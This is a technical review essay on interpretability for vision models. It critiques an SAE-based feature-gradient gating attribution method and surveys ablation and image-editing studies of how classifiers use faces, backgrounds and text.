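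The thesis reports that the gated map's SaCo advantage over the shuffled version is 7.3 per cent for chest X-rays, 8.9 per cent for endoscopy and 39.3 per cent for ImageNet. The first two figures are differences in score multiplied by 100, while the ImageNet figure is a relative gain. The differences in score from the table are 0.073, 0.089 and 0.095, so the ImageNet advantage is not much larger than the others. On endoscopy, the shuffled gate still beat plain TransMM by 0.063, about two-fifths of the real gate's gain. That part of the gain cannot depend on the features' meaning, and Šula attributes such gains to incidental noise reduction from sparsity.

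The thesis also tested each half of the score separately. A gate using only total feature activation gave modest improvements. A gate using only the summed gradients did no better than TransMM on most layers and measures, although it beat the full method on SaCo for endoscopy. Neither result is much evidence about concepts, because total activation doesn't depend on the class, and the summed gradients equal g multiplied by the sum of the decoder's directions, a vector that is the same for every patch.

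A fairer control is the workshop paper's "Direct" method, which uses g · x as the patch score and leaves out the SAE. It keeps everything the gate needs except the division into features, so the difference between the gated map's faithfulness scores and Direct's is the SAE's contribution. The supplement relates the two patch scores algebraically but doesn't list Direct's test results. It claims that the SAE's breakdown shows which features contributed, which Direct's single number can't do. This helps someone investigating a map understand the gate, but it isn't evidence that the map is more accurate.

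*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) draws maps for words in image captions to compare SAEs with transcoders, which learn to predict a layer's output from its input. The same algebra applies because the paper also sums the product of activation, direction and gradient over all the features at a patch. For a given gradient, two dictionaries can produce different maps of this kind only if their reconstructions differ. For the features themselves to matter, a method would have to treat them differently before adding them up, for instance by leaving out those that are active for many classes, and feature-gradient gating doesn't do this.

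### Evidence against the class is not irrelevant

The gate responds to the estimated effect on one logit, which can differ greatly from how relevant or discriminative a patch's contents are. The contents of the dimmed patches are nevertheless described as irrelevant or non-discriminative. The next table uses the same settings as the earlier example (median 0.2, scaled deviation 0.4).

| What the patch contains | Patch score | Gate |
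|---|---|---|
| Something that leaves the class's logit unchanged | 0 | 0.57 |
| Something that raises the logits of the class and its rivals by 1.0 each | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Something that lowers the class's logit by 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.17 |

A feature with no effect on the logit adds nothing to the patch's score. If an irrelevant face shares a patch with an informative collar, the collar alone determines the gate, which brightens the face too. A feature that supports the predicted class and its rivals equally also gets a bright gate, because the gradient of a single logit doesn't include the rivals' logits. Only features that lower the predicted class's logit dim a patch strongly, and the more they lower it, the darker the patch becomes.

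*Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating* reports that feature 28865 in layer 7, which responds to the faces of dogs and wolves, drove the dimming of patches in pictures labelled komondor, Irish wolfhound, flat-coated retriever and basenji. It explains that such a feature does not separate breeds, so it "receives moderate suppression" in favour of ears, coat and muzzle. But a feature that raised the logits of all breeds would contribute positively to each of them. In the three-class basenji example, the dog face raised the basenji logit by 3.0, more than anything else in the picture, and this gate would have made it the brightest part of the map. If the feature did drive the dimming, its estimated effect on those breeds' logits must have been negative.

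A dog's face may count against "basenji" because of how CLIP scores a class. CLIP scales the image's vector to a fixed length before comparing it with the vector for the class name, so the logit depends on the angle between them. If an image vector has 3 units in the direction of "lab coat" and nothing else, the cosine of the angle, CLIP's measure of similarity, is 1. Adding 4 units of "face" at right angles lowers the cosine to 3/5. The face lowers the lab-coat logit only because it lengthens the vector, so that scaling shrinks the lab-coat part. It would lower the apron logit in much the same way.

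If that is what happens, the face lowers the class's logit but does little to help choose between garments, so both descriptions would be partly right. Checking this would require comparing the class with its rivals. The simplest way to build that comparison into the gate would be to replace the gradient of the class's logit with the gradient of its log-probability, or of the difference between its logit and a rival's. The gate would then work as the captions describe.

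### Faces, text, red backgrounds and fur

To find out what the gate was doing, Šula ranked ImageNet images by their combined improvement on the three measures and took the top 100. He located the patches whose attribution had changed most and, for each, found the feature that contributed most to the change. He then named these features by looking at the ten validation images that activated each one most strongly.

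A layer 6 feature detected human and animal faces, and a layer 9 feature detected only human faces. Their contributions were negative in pictures of academic gowns and cloaks, where the face belongs to the wearer, but also in pictures of golden retrievers. Šula calls faces confounders for clothing, but this can't explain the retriever result, because a retriever's face is part of the animal that the label names.

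Other features responded to printed text. The thesis shows one that dimmed copyright labels. In the workshop paper, a different text feature dimmed a watermark, a date stamp, the brand name on a photocopier and the words "FUEL DOOR" beside an odometer. The watermark and date stamp look like clutter, but the brand name and the words "FUEL DOOR" could well help to identify the object. According to the supplement, this text feature "receives the strongest negative gradients" and often dims text that is irrelevant to the class. If the gradients are right, the feature was relevant, because it was among the strongest evidence against the predicted classes.

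Features for red areas dimmed cloth behind hampers and perfume bottles, and in the workshop paper they dimmed parts of pictures labelled junco, car wheel, church and ballplayer. The thesis also lists bell peppers and flamingos, where redness is a reasonable clue to the class. Šula says the dimmed regions in those pictures added little. One feature in layer 10 had no clear subject and dimmed edges, blur and gradual changes of shade across many classes. He interprets it as a filter for background noise.

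The fur feature brightened patches in pictures of schipperkes and border collies but dimmed them in pictures of Pekinese. Šula suggests that the gate gives generic fur less weight when a breed's facial shape is more informative. A simpler reading is that the model treats this kind of fur as evidence for some breeds and against others, in which case the feature does discriminate between breeds. Either way, the gate doesn't dim a fixed list of generic features, which is a point in its favour because always dimming fur would have made the border collie map worse.

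These examples can't show how often dimming a face or a watermark helps, because Šula selected only pictures whose maps improved. A fairer check would take random patches where the face feature is active and compare the gate's effect on them with the effect of masking them.

Naming a single feature per patch is also a problem because the largest contributor to a patch's change may account for little of it. The supplement lists 30 SAE layers across the three datasets, and in 15 of them more than 1,000 features are active on the average patch. In layer 6 of the ImageNet model, which contains the face detector, the average is about 1,700. Hundreds of smaller contributions may therefore have decided whether the gate rose or fell. The names are uncertain too, because the patches where a feature is most active may not be what activates it. Han and colleagues recovered a feature's activation better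 by inserting the patches their method had identified as causes than by inserting the most active ones.

The pictures don't seem to come from the configurations in the test results either. In the thesis, the ImageNet tests used gates in layers 5, 6 and 10, but the human-face feature and one of the red features are in layer 9. The layers selected in the workshop paper were 3, 4 and 9, but its face, text, red and dog-face features are in layers 6 and 7. The pictures may still be typical of the method, but they don't directly explain the scores.

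Šula also examined pictures in which gating lowered the faithfulness scores. In one, the fur feature that had brightened border collies dimmed the coat of a giant panda. He says the method mistook defining fur for background noise, but the gate does not represent background and responds only to the estimated effect on the logit. The estimate may have been wrong, or the patch may have contained other evidence that the dimming hid. The Pekinese's fur is dimmed in much the same way, but this counts as a success rather than a failure because of the masking tests, whose results a person looking at a heatmap does not have.

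A layer-6 feature for feathers and animal skin caused more of that layer's failures than any other feature. It acted as a suppressor in 96 per cent of cases. This may help when a bird sits against a busy background, but in pictures of vultures and bald eagles the gate dimmed the birds and left blank silhouettes. A rule against generic features would target feathers, because they occur across many classes of bird. Yet the scores fell when the gate removed them, so the model had evidently used something in those patches.

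Dimming text in the map carries a different risk, because it could hide a classifier's reliance on that text. Šula writes that suppressing the copyright labels was "probably preventing the model from exploiting metadata text as prediction shortcuts". It can't have done so, because the gate changes only the map, and a classifier that relied on a copyright label would still rely on it. Šula wants faithful maps in medicine to catch models that exploit marks specific to one hospital, and suppressing such marks in the map would work against that aim.

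To find out whether the model uses the text, a researcher has to change the model's computation. *Interpretable and Testable Vision* (2025) treats a heatmap as a source of hypotheses, which a researcher can test by switching off SAE features inside the network. If the text feature's contribution is really negative, switching it off should raise the predicted class's logit. If the logit falls instead, the gate has been suppressing evidence that the model used in favour of its answer.

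## Measuring which features are generic and removing them from the network

Switching off the text feature would show how one feature affects one logit. A rule against generic features also requires a way to identify which of an SAE's thousands of features are generic. Researchers have scored features by which classes activate them and by how much damage removing them from the network causes, but these scores often conflict.

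### Scoring a feature

A common score is the class selectivity index, which Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted from neuroscience. It starts from a feature's average activation on the pictures of each class. If μ_max is the highest of these averages and μ_rest is the mean over all the other classes, the index is

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

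A feature that is equally active for every class scores 0, and one that is active for a single class scores 1.

Suppose that a classifier has 1,000 classes, 100 of them dog breeds. A dog-face feature has an average activation of 2.1 for basenjis, 2.0 for every other breed and 0.1 for everything that isn't a dog. Among the breeds alone, its index for basenjis is 0.1/4.1 = 0.02, so it looks generic. Over all 1,000 classes, the mean activation for the other classes is 0.29 and the index is 0.76. If the only classes were "dog" and "not dog", the index would be 0.90. The feature separates dogs from everything else very well but barely helps to tell breeds apart, so whether it is generic depends on which classes are being compared.

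The index is also a poor guide to how many classes a feature serves. A feature with an average activation of 2.1 for basenjis and 0.1 for all other classes would score 0.91, not far above the dog face's 0.76, although it serves one class instead of 100. Entropy, a measure of spread, separates the two better. Entropy divided by its largest possible value is 0 for a feature that serves one class, log 100 / log 1,000 = 0.67 for one that serves 100 classes equally, and 1 for one that serves all 1,000 equally. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) applies entropy to the class labels of the 50 patches that activate a feature most strongly.

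Neither score depends on what the network does with the feature, but the result of ablation does. Ablation can separate shared from discriminative evidence if the researcher compares the change in the target's logit with the changes in its rivals' logits. In the earlier three-class example, removing the dog face leaves the basenji's lead over the Irish wolfhound at 2.0 but cuts its lead over the lab coat from 4.3 to 1.5. Sharma records the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the highest rival logit. In this example, the margin falls only from 2.0 to 1.5, because the lab coat replaces the wolfhound as the nearest rival. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, instead compare the target's logit with the mean over all classes, which gives distant rivals more weight.

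### Whether selective units matter more

Researchers first ran such tests on single units, which in a convolutional network are channels, each with its whole grid of activations. Explanations of networks often relied on pictures of what highly selective units responded to, and Morcos and colleagues tested whether those units mattered more than the rest. They used a small network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the loss on test pictures rose.

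A unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much damage removing it would do. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where removing unselective units tended to do more harm. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Removing selective units from the ImageNet network also did no more harm than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues cautioned that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as faces.

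They had also averaged the damage over all classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured it for each class separately, in networks trained on ImageNet and on Places, a dataset of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered one network's overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by 0.06 points.

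In the last convolutional layer of that network, more than half of the units each lowered at least one class's accuracy by over 10 points when removed. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, while removing random units had a negligible effect. Selectivity did predict the damage to a unit's worst-hit class. Chance partly explains why the worst of 365 classes looks bad, but removing random directions from the activations did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing units did. How well a unit matched a human concept was a weaker predictor than selectivity, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that concept units contribute to many classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise reports that some units matter to most classes and others only to a few.

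Ablation of single units has a blind spot. If several units carry the same information, removing one of them does little harm, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the information is unimportant. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this problem by changing what the networks learned. They trained them to minimise

cross-entropy − α · (mean selectivity index),

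where cross-entropy is the usual classification loss. A negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them.

In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, lowering the mean selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. Even at 0.12, accuracy was no worse than after ordinary training. A CIFAR-10 network lost only about 2 points when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network, to about 25 per cent in the Tiny ImageNet one when the encouragement was strong. Networks can evidently classify well with mostly unselective units, so a low index is no reason to ignore a unit.

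This conclusion may not carry over to SAE features, which are combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos also looked for the most selective combination of units in each layer. Discouraging selectivity in individual units generally made this combination less selective, but it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. Late layers may therefore have kept class-selective directions even when their individual units were unselective.

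### Deleting SAE features

Sharma tested SAE features directly in a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 70 aircraft families with 92.2 per cent accuracy. The SAE has 8,192 features and takes as input the network's last feature layer, which divides each picture into a 7 by 7 grid. Sharma picked eight features with recognisable subjects and, for each feature, ran two tests on the 50 patches where it was most active. One test blurred a block of up to 3 by 3 patches around the active patch. The other set the feature to zero across the whole grid.

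| Dominant subject of the feature | Share of top patches from one family | Predictions changed by blurring | Fall in margin after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flap-track fairings (housings under the wing) | 0.36 | 54% | 0.000 |
| Windows on airliners | 0.78 | 12% | 0.016 |
| Cockpits of old warplanes | 0.78 | 38% | 0.033 |
| Windows on business jets | 0.90 | 16% | 0.043 |
| Struts between a biplane's wings | 0.98 | 6% | 0.186 |
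| Rear landing gear, Boeing 737 | 1.00 | 4% | 0.114 |
| Rear landing gear, Dash 8 | 1.00 | 24% | 0.160 |
| Wing and engine area, Boeing 747 | 1.00 | 22% | 0.352 |

Blurring the regions marked by the features changed 22 per cent of the predictions on average, compared with 4.5 per cent for random blocks. Deleting the features changed none. The fairing feature, the least selective of the eight, marked the regions that mattered most, yet deleting it had no measurable effect on the margin. Evidence shared between classes can't explain this, because the true class's logit also fell by only 0.012. Probably either other features carried the same information or the blur removed something else that mattered, since a full block covers almost a fifth of the picture. Sharma suggests that the evidence is distributed over several features and places. The most selective features had the largest effects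 on the margin, but only eight hand-picked features were tested, so this pattern may not hold generally.

Removing a single feature can do far more damage than this. In Flovik's *SALVE* (2025), the network distinguishes the ten classes of Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet that includes churches, golf balls and petrol pumps. Flovik edits the weights of the last layer instead of the activations. The weight w from activation j to a class becomes

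w · max(0, 1 − α|d_j|),

where d_j is the j-th entry of the feature's decoder direction and α sets the strength of the edit. Suppressing the "Church" feature took accuracy on churches almost to zero and hardly affected the other classes. One reason may be that ten dissimilar classes leave room for one dominant feature each, whereas aircraft families share most of their parts. The edit is also blunter than a deletion, because it shrinks every weight that the feature's direction touches, including weights that other features rely on.

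Flovik measures a class's reliance on a feature by the value of α at which the class's logit, without its constant term, reaches zero. A lower value means the prediction depends more on that feature's direction. For weak edits, this value is roughly z/R, where z is the logit without its constant term and R is the sum of the logit's parts, each multiplied by |d_j|. For example, if z is 6 and R is 3, the logit would reach zero at an α of about 2.

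A "Tower" feature in the same network was active for both churches and petrol pumps, so a selectivity score might class it as shared. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, left accuracy on churches largely unchanged, and slightly raised accuracy on chain saws. Flovik infers that the network depends on the feature to recognize some old, column-shaped pumps, that it can recognize churches from other cues, and that the feature counts against chain saws. A map that dimmed the feature as generic would hide important evidence in the pictures of petrol pumps.

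Giving each feature a list of the classes it serves would preserve such differences. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *ClasSAE*, train an SAE to produce these lists as it learns. Each of its 16,384 features claims classes from a shared budget that averages 40 classes per feature, so some become specialists and others generalists. Training rewards the SAE when the features active on a picture are ones that have claimed the picture's class. In a simplified limit, a feature claims a class when

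log [P(active given the class) / P(active)]

exceeds a threshold. Suppose the dog-face feature is active in 90 per cent of dog pictures and 5 per cent of the rest. In the classifier with 100 breeds among 1,000 equally common classes, it is active in 13.5 per cent of all pictures. The logarithm is then 1.9 for every breed and −1.0 for every other class, so the feature could claim all the breeds and nothing else.

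The researchers trained *ClasSAE* on CLIP's representations of ImageNet pictures and compared its lists with lists computed separately from held-out pictures. On a score that counts both false and missed claims, where 1 is perfect, the three versions of *ClasSAE* reached 0.80 to 0.85, and the best ordinary SAE reached 0.68. Training on shuffled labels reduced the score to 0.01. The lists also helped with editing. When the researchers removed 600 features for a class, the damage was more confined to that class than with ordinary SAEs. With only 20 features removed, *ClasSAE* did much worse than most of the others, because it spreads a class over more features. The main version also reproduced less of the variance in CLIP's representations than the ordinary SAE closest to it in design, 93.4 per cent against 97.3 per cent.

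These lists record which features are associated with which classes. The labels also influenced which features the SAE learned, so it may split CLIP's activations along class boundaries that CLIP doesn't use in its own computation. The lists would help someone choose which features to ablate, but they can't replace the ablation.

### Features that look like background

A rule against generic features would probably also dim features that are active in the background. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Into the Rabbit Hull* that some of these features carry evidence about the object. They studied DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images, and trained an SAE with 32,000 features on its activations. They then added a linear classifier for ImageNet and scored each feature by multiplying its average activation by its effect on a class's logit.

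For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, the three highest-scoring features typically included one that Fel and colleagues call an "Elsewhere" concept. It is active on the patches around the animal and inactive on the animal itself, so its activation map looks like that of a background detector. But the activation disappeared when they masked the animal. They also applied 8,000 random masks to each picture and found that the animal was the region that most affected the activation. They read the concept as "not the object, but the object exists", although they allow that the surrounding patches may simply be sharing evidence about the animal.

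This arrangement makes sense because the classifier uses the average of all 256 patches as well as the class token. If a rabbit covers 50 patches, the other 206 can also carry evidence for "rabbit", which may help when something hides part of the animal. Anyone who named features from their activation maps would label this feature "grass" or "background", and a rule against background features would remove some of the strongest evidence for the class.

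The score is limited because it uses one class's logit at a time, so it counts evidence shared between classes in full. Fel and colleagues show that the classifier uses "Elsewhere" concepts, but not how much these concepts contribute to the choice between similar animals.

Han and colleagues found a similar mismatch in CLIP between where a feature is active and what activates it. One feature, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of floor. When they traced its activation back to the input, the patches responsible showed spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature was active only when a frowning face was also present. They examined the first 100 features in each layer by hand and judged about 14 per cent of those in layer 22 to be misplaced in this way. Such features were rare before layer 9. A gate like Šula's acts on the patch where a feature is active, so in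 the later layers it could brighten the floor and leave the pills dim.

Features that are active almost everywhere are another obvious target for suppression, since they have almost no class selectivity. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun and Stolfo (2025) tested whether these dense features are accidents of SAE training. They removed the features' directions from a language model's activations and trained new SAEs on what remained. If dense features were accidents of training, new ones should have appeared, but few did. Sun and Stolfo also found that some dense features have specific functions, for example tracking position in the text or regulating how spread out the model's predictions are.

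Vision transformers have similar features. Fel and colleagues found three dense ones that signal position in the picture. Kim and colleagues, who annotated 6,600 features in three vision transformers, describe detectors for particular rows, columns and patches that together cover the whole picture. A detector for the top row isn't evidence for any class, but the network may rely on it when processing other features, much as it may rely on a suppressor variable. But the evidence that dense features are useful comes from language models, so their importance to image classification remains uncertain.

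### What to put in a removed feature's place

The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the removed activation, and zero can be a misleading choice. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) tests this on register tokens, which are extra tokens, tied to no image patch, that the model uses to hold information about the whole image. The paper replaces the registers after every layer and measures how well a linear classifier can still identify ImageNet classes.

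| Replacement for the registers | Accuracy, DINOv2 with registers | Accuracy, DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original registers) | 67.3% | 62.0% |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 25.4% |
| Average over 5,000 pictures | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| Noise with the same mean and variance | 67.0% | 62.0% |
| Registers from other pictures | 67.8% | 62.0% |

DINOv3's classifier works just as well with registers taken from unrelated pictures, so it needs plausible values there, not information about the particular picture. Replacing the registers with zeros makes the model seem to depend heavily on their contents, because a vector of zeros is unlike anything the later layers normally receive, and the disturbance grows as it passes through them. Gentler replacements can still reveal real dependence. When Parodi and colleagues replaced the class token with its average, accuracy fell to 0.1 per cent, which is chance. They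 recommend using an average, or values from other pictures, alongside zeros. They tested only registers in frozen models, so SAE features need their own checks.

Replacing units with their averages can do more damage than setting them to zero, as it did in the CIFAR-10 networks of Morcos and colleagues. Those units pass through a ReLU, so zero was probably a common input to the layers above.

The same reasoning suggests how to treat SAE features. A sparse feature is zero on most patches, so setting it to zero gives it an ordinary value. Zero is as unusual for a dense feature as it is for a register. Kim and colleagues replace each feature's value with its median over the dataset. This handles both cases, because the median is zero for a feature that is active on 3 per cent of patches and above zero for one that is active on most of them. Even then, the resulting combination of features may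 be unusual, such as eyes and a muzzle with no dog face.

### From an ablation to a map

Ablation measures how much a chosen output depends on a feature while everything else stays in place. If replacing the feature with a plausible value still changes the output, the model was using the feature, and an attribution map for that output misrepresents the model if it hides the feature.

It is harder to interpret a feature whose removal has no effect. Suppose the basenji logit rises by 3 points when the ears, the muzzle or both are visible. When both are visible, removing either feature alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the logit by 3 points. A rule that suppressed every feature with no effect of its own would erase both from the map and leave those 3 points unexplained. Sharma proposes ablating groups of related features for this reason. A researcher would still have to guess which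 features belong together, because 8,192 features form more than 33 million pairs.

Even when ablating a feature has a clear effect, whether the map should display it depends on which rival class the reader has in mind, as with the dog face. Ablation also doesn't determine where in the picture to draw the feature's contribution. For example, deleting an "Elsewhere" concept would lower the rabbit's logit by some amount. A map based on where the concept is active would place that amount on the grass, while one that traced the activation back to its cause would place it on the rabbit.

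## Changing the faces, backgrounds and text in images

Ablation works only if the researcher has found the right feature and a plausible replacement value. Editing the photograph requires neither. The researcher blurs the face, swaps the background or erases the text, then runs the unchanged model on both versions and compares the answers. This test works without an attribution method or SAE, even on commercial models whose activations outsiders can't see.

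Redundant features are also less of a problem, because painting over a face removes the input to every feature that responds to it. It is hard to change only the face, but if an edit does so and the scores change, a map that hides the face leaves out something the model used.

### Faces

The largest test of faces comes from privacy research. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) found at least one face in 17 per cent of 1.43 million ImageNet pictures, although only three of the 1,000 classes are kinds of people. The share was 59 per cent in the clothing classes and under 2 per cent in the bird classes. They blurred every face or covered it with a gray rectangle, and trained 15 network architectures from scratch on each version. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points with blurring and 0.9 points with covering. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer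 as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses, fell by 0.4 points with blurring and 0.7 points with covering.

Because these networks were trained on edited pictures, the result shows that a network can learn to do without faces, but not whether ordinary networks ignore them. A second experiment in the same paper is more relevant to what attribution maps are meant to explain. Yang and colleagues tested 24 networks, already trained on ordinary pictures, on edited ones. Average top-5 accuracy fell from 90.7 per cent to 89.9 with blurring, 89.6 with gray rectangles and 89.2 with blue ones.

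The edit doesn't change pictures without faces, so the whole loss comes from pictures with faces. If these also make up 17 per cent of the test pictures, the loss from blurring is between 4 and 5 points on them. The gray and blue rectangles both hide the face completely, so the gap between them must come from their colour.

Some classes lost far more accuracy than the average. In the networks trained and tested on blurred pictures, top-5 accuracy fell by 8.9 points for harmonicas, 8.7 for masks and 6.0 for snorkels. Snorkel is one of the classes for which Šula, Lukasiewicz and Menzat called human faces irrelevant. But we can't tell from this edit whether they were wrong, because the blur also destroyed part of the snorkel. The face boxes covered on average 31 per cent of the box around it. In general, classes lost more accuracy when faces covered more of the object (a correlation of 0.46).

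Lab coats and academic gowns would make a cleaner test because the face is usually above the garment. If Šula's estimate is right and faces count against "academic gown", blurring them should raise that class's score. Such gains would offset losses in other classes in an average over all classes, so a small average effect doesn't mean that every class is unaffected.

A human face can raise a classifier's score for a fish. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reverses the usual test by altering a photograph until the score for a chosen class rises. When that class was tench, the altered photographs contained human faces and hands, because many of the training photographs show an angler holding the fish.

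More recently, *Privacy Blur* (2025) also reported slightly lower but comparable average accuracy on ImageNet after several kinds of face blurring. It describes ImageNet classification as not requiring information around the face, which is fair for most classes but not for harmonicas or snorkels.

### Backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and fish, and made several edited versions of each picture, creating a collection called ImageNet-9. In one version they replaced the object with pieces of the surrounding background. In others they cut the object out and pasted it onto the background of another picture, from either the same class or a random one. The table gives the range of accuracy over five networks trained on the full ImageNet and five trained only on the nine classes. Guessing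 would score 11 per cent.

| Version of the picture | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91–97% | 87–98% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 70–85% | 76–91% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 56–78% | 54–78% |
| Background only | 12–21% | 42–46% |

Xiao and colleagues measure reliance on the background as the difference in accuracy between objects pasted onto a background of the right class and objects pasted onto one of a random class. This difference was 6 to 14 points for the ImageNet networks and 13 to 22 for the others. Comparing the random backgrounds with the original pictures would have given a much larger and misleading figure, because moving an object to another background of the right class already lowered the ImageNet networks' accuracy by 11 to 21 points. In all five of those networks, this first drop was larger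 than the further drop from using a background of a random class. Some of the first drop may come from rough edges around the cut-out, and some from losing the object's own surroundings.

The networks trained on nine classes were also much better at classifying backgrounds alone. Xiao and colleagues checked whether the number of classes or the amount of training data explained the difference, and found no evidence for either. A background can apparently be strong evidence for one network and nearly useless for another, even when both were trained on ImageNet photographs.

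For 87.5 per cent of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. For about 35 per cent of the test pictures, correct classification seemed to depend on the original background. The network classified these pictures correctly when they were whole but failed when the object was on a random background. This figure is probably too high, because it includes pictures misclassified because of the cutting and pasting.

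Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, ran a finer version of this test on 35 current and older models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. They painted the objects out of 1,137 photographs and pasted in objects from 918 classes. They ranked the pairings by how much the new object's class differed from the photograph's original class, measured by the angle between the two classes' weights in ten trained classifiers. In every model, accuracy fell steadily as the difference grew, by 9 to 19 points between the most and least similar pairings. The decline persisted after they controlled for the object's size and position and for visible edges.

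They also tested the backgrounds with no object in them. Six representative models named the missing object's class 13.3 per cent of the time on average, against about 0.1 per cent by chance. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one, compared with about 3 per cent by chance. A background thus often points to the right group of classes without identifying the member. Like the water behind the gull, it is evidence that the classes in the group share and that distinguishes them from the hundreds of classes outside it.

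Natural scenes mostly lowered accuracy on unrelated objects pasted into them, but in some settings, more often human ones such as rooms or streets, accuracy rose as the object became less related to the scene. Bersch and colleagues can't yet explain this. A rule that treated all backgrounds alike would therefore group together evidence for the class, evidence against it and scenery that made no difference.

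Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, also vary in how they respond. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) replaced everything except one object with gray and asked two models to pick the object's name from eight options. LLaVA 1.5's accuracy rose from 62 to 71 per cent, while InternVL3.5's fell from 91 to 76. The seven wrong options were objects typical of seven other kinds of scene, so a model that recognised a kitchen could often find the answer with little information from the object itself. The kitchen would have helped much less if all eight options had been kitchen objects.

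*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) avoided most editing problems by comparing ordinary photographs. For each class, a language model listed cues that often appear with the object, such as a street around a fire hydrant. An object detector found photographs with and without each cue, and the researchers asked several vision-language models whether the object was there. On 100 ImageNet classes, Qwen3.5, released in 2026, recognised the object in 97.0 per cent of pictures with the cue and 83.3 per cent of those without it. When the object was absent, the model reported it in 18.8 per cent of pictures with the cue and 1.9 per cent of those without it.

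These figures describe the strongest cue found for each class, so a typical cue has a smaller effect. Photographs with and without a street may also differ in other ways, such as the size of the hydrant. The effects varied widely between classes, as they did with blurred faces.

### Text

Text in an image can count as evidence for one class and against nearly all the others. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, noticed that many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, usually naming a carton factory or someone who works there, but none of the carton pictures in the validation set has one. They added a translucent Chinese watermark to every validation picture and tested a wide range of models. On average, accuracy over all classes fell by 10.7 percentage points, while accuracy on cartons rose by 26.7. The effect was stronger in ResNet-50.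 Its overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent, and its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The watermark didn't have to match the wording in the training pictures to have this effect.

Attraction to "carton" doesn't explain all of the drop in accuracy. One version of CLIP lost 4.4 points overall, but its average probability for "carton" rose by only 0.01 points. The watermark sits in the middle of the picture and may have obscured the object. Testing a meaningless smudge of the same size and opacity would show how much of the loss came from obscuring the object.

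Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) use a better control in *SCAM*. They photographed 1,162 scenes of an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside a note reading "taxi". For the comparison picture, they painted over the word in the note's colour, removing only the writing. Each model had to choose between the object and the written word.

| Model | Accuracy with the word covered | Accuracy with the word visible |
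|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L/14), OpenAI's training data | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14), CommonPool training data | 99.5% | 74.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The average loss across 99 CLIP-type models was 26 points. The first two rows show the same architecture trained on different data, and one loses more than twice as much as the other. The last three rows show large vision-language models, since replaced by newer ones, which were much less affected. The test maximizes the written word's influence by making it the only alternative to the correct label. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, a note reading "taxi" might have little effect on the choice between a clock and a barometer.

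The text features that Šula's gate dimmed came from a version of CLIP, a type of model in which writing in an image often changes the answer. Erasing the words "FUEL DOOR" from the picture of the odometer would be a simple way to check whether the gate should have dimmed those features.

Models trained without captions may treat text differently. *SwordBench* (2026) tested text watermarks on ten ImageNet classes and selected the pairs of class and watermark in which the text greatly reduced accuracy. It suggests that DINOv2, one such model, doesn't pick up hints from text the way CLIP does. This may not be true of its successor, DINOv3. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, added written words to photographs and examined how each model's representation changed. In the two largest DINOv3 models, the words "Germany" and "Berlin"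 produced similar changes, and class names resembled pictures of the things they name. The DINOv2 models mostly grouped words by their appearance.

This shows that the large DINOv3 models represent what some written words mean. Only a test like the one with sticky notes could show whether a word would change the prediction of a classifier built on them.

### One list for every class

A list of features to suppress in all maps would probably include faces, backgrounds and text. Suppressing them would be right for many classes, but it would hide evidence for tench, which can come from faces, and for carton, which can come from text. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) collected pictures of bird feeders without hummingbirds that four different classifiers still labelled "hummingbird". It also found that jets of water served as evidence for both "fireboat" and "fountain", so even for a single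 class, whether a map should show the water depends on which other class is being considered.

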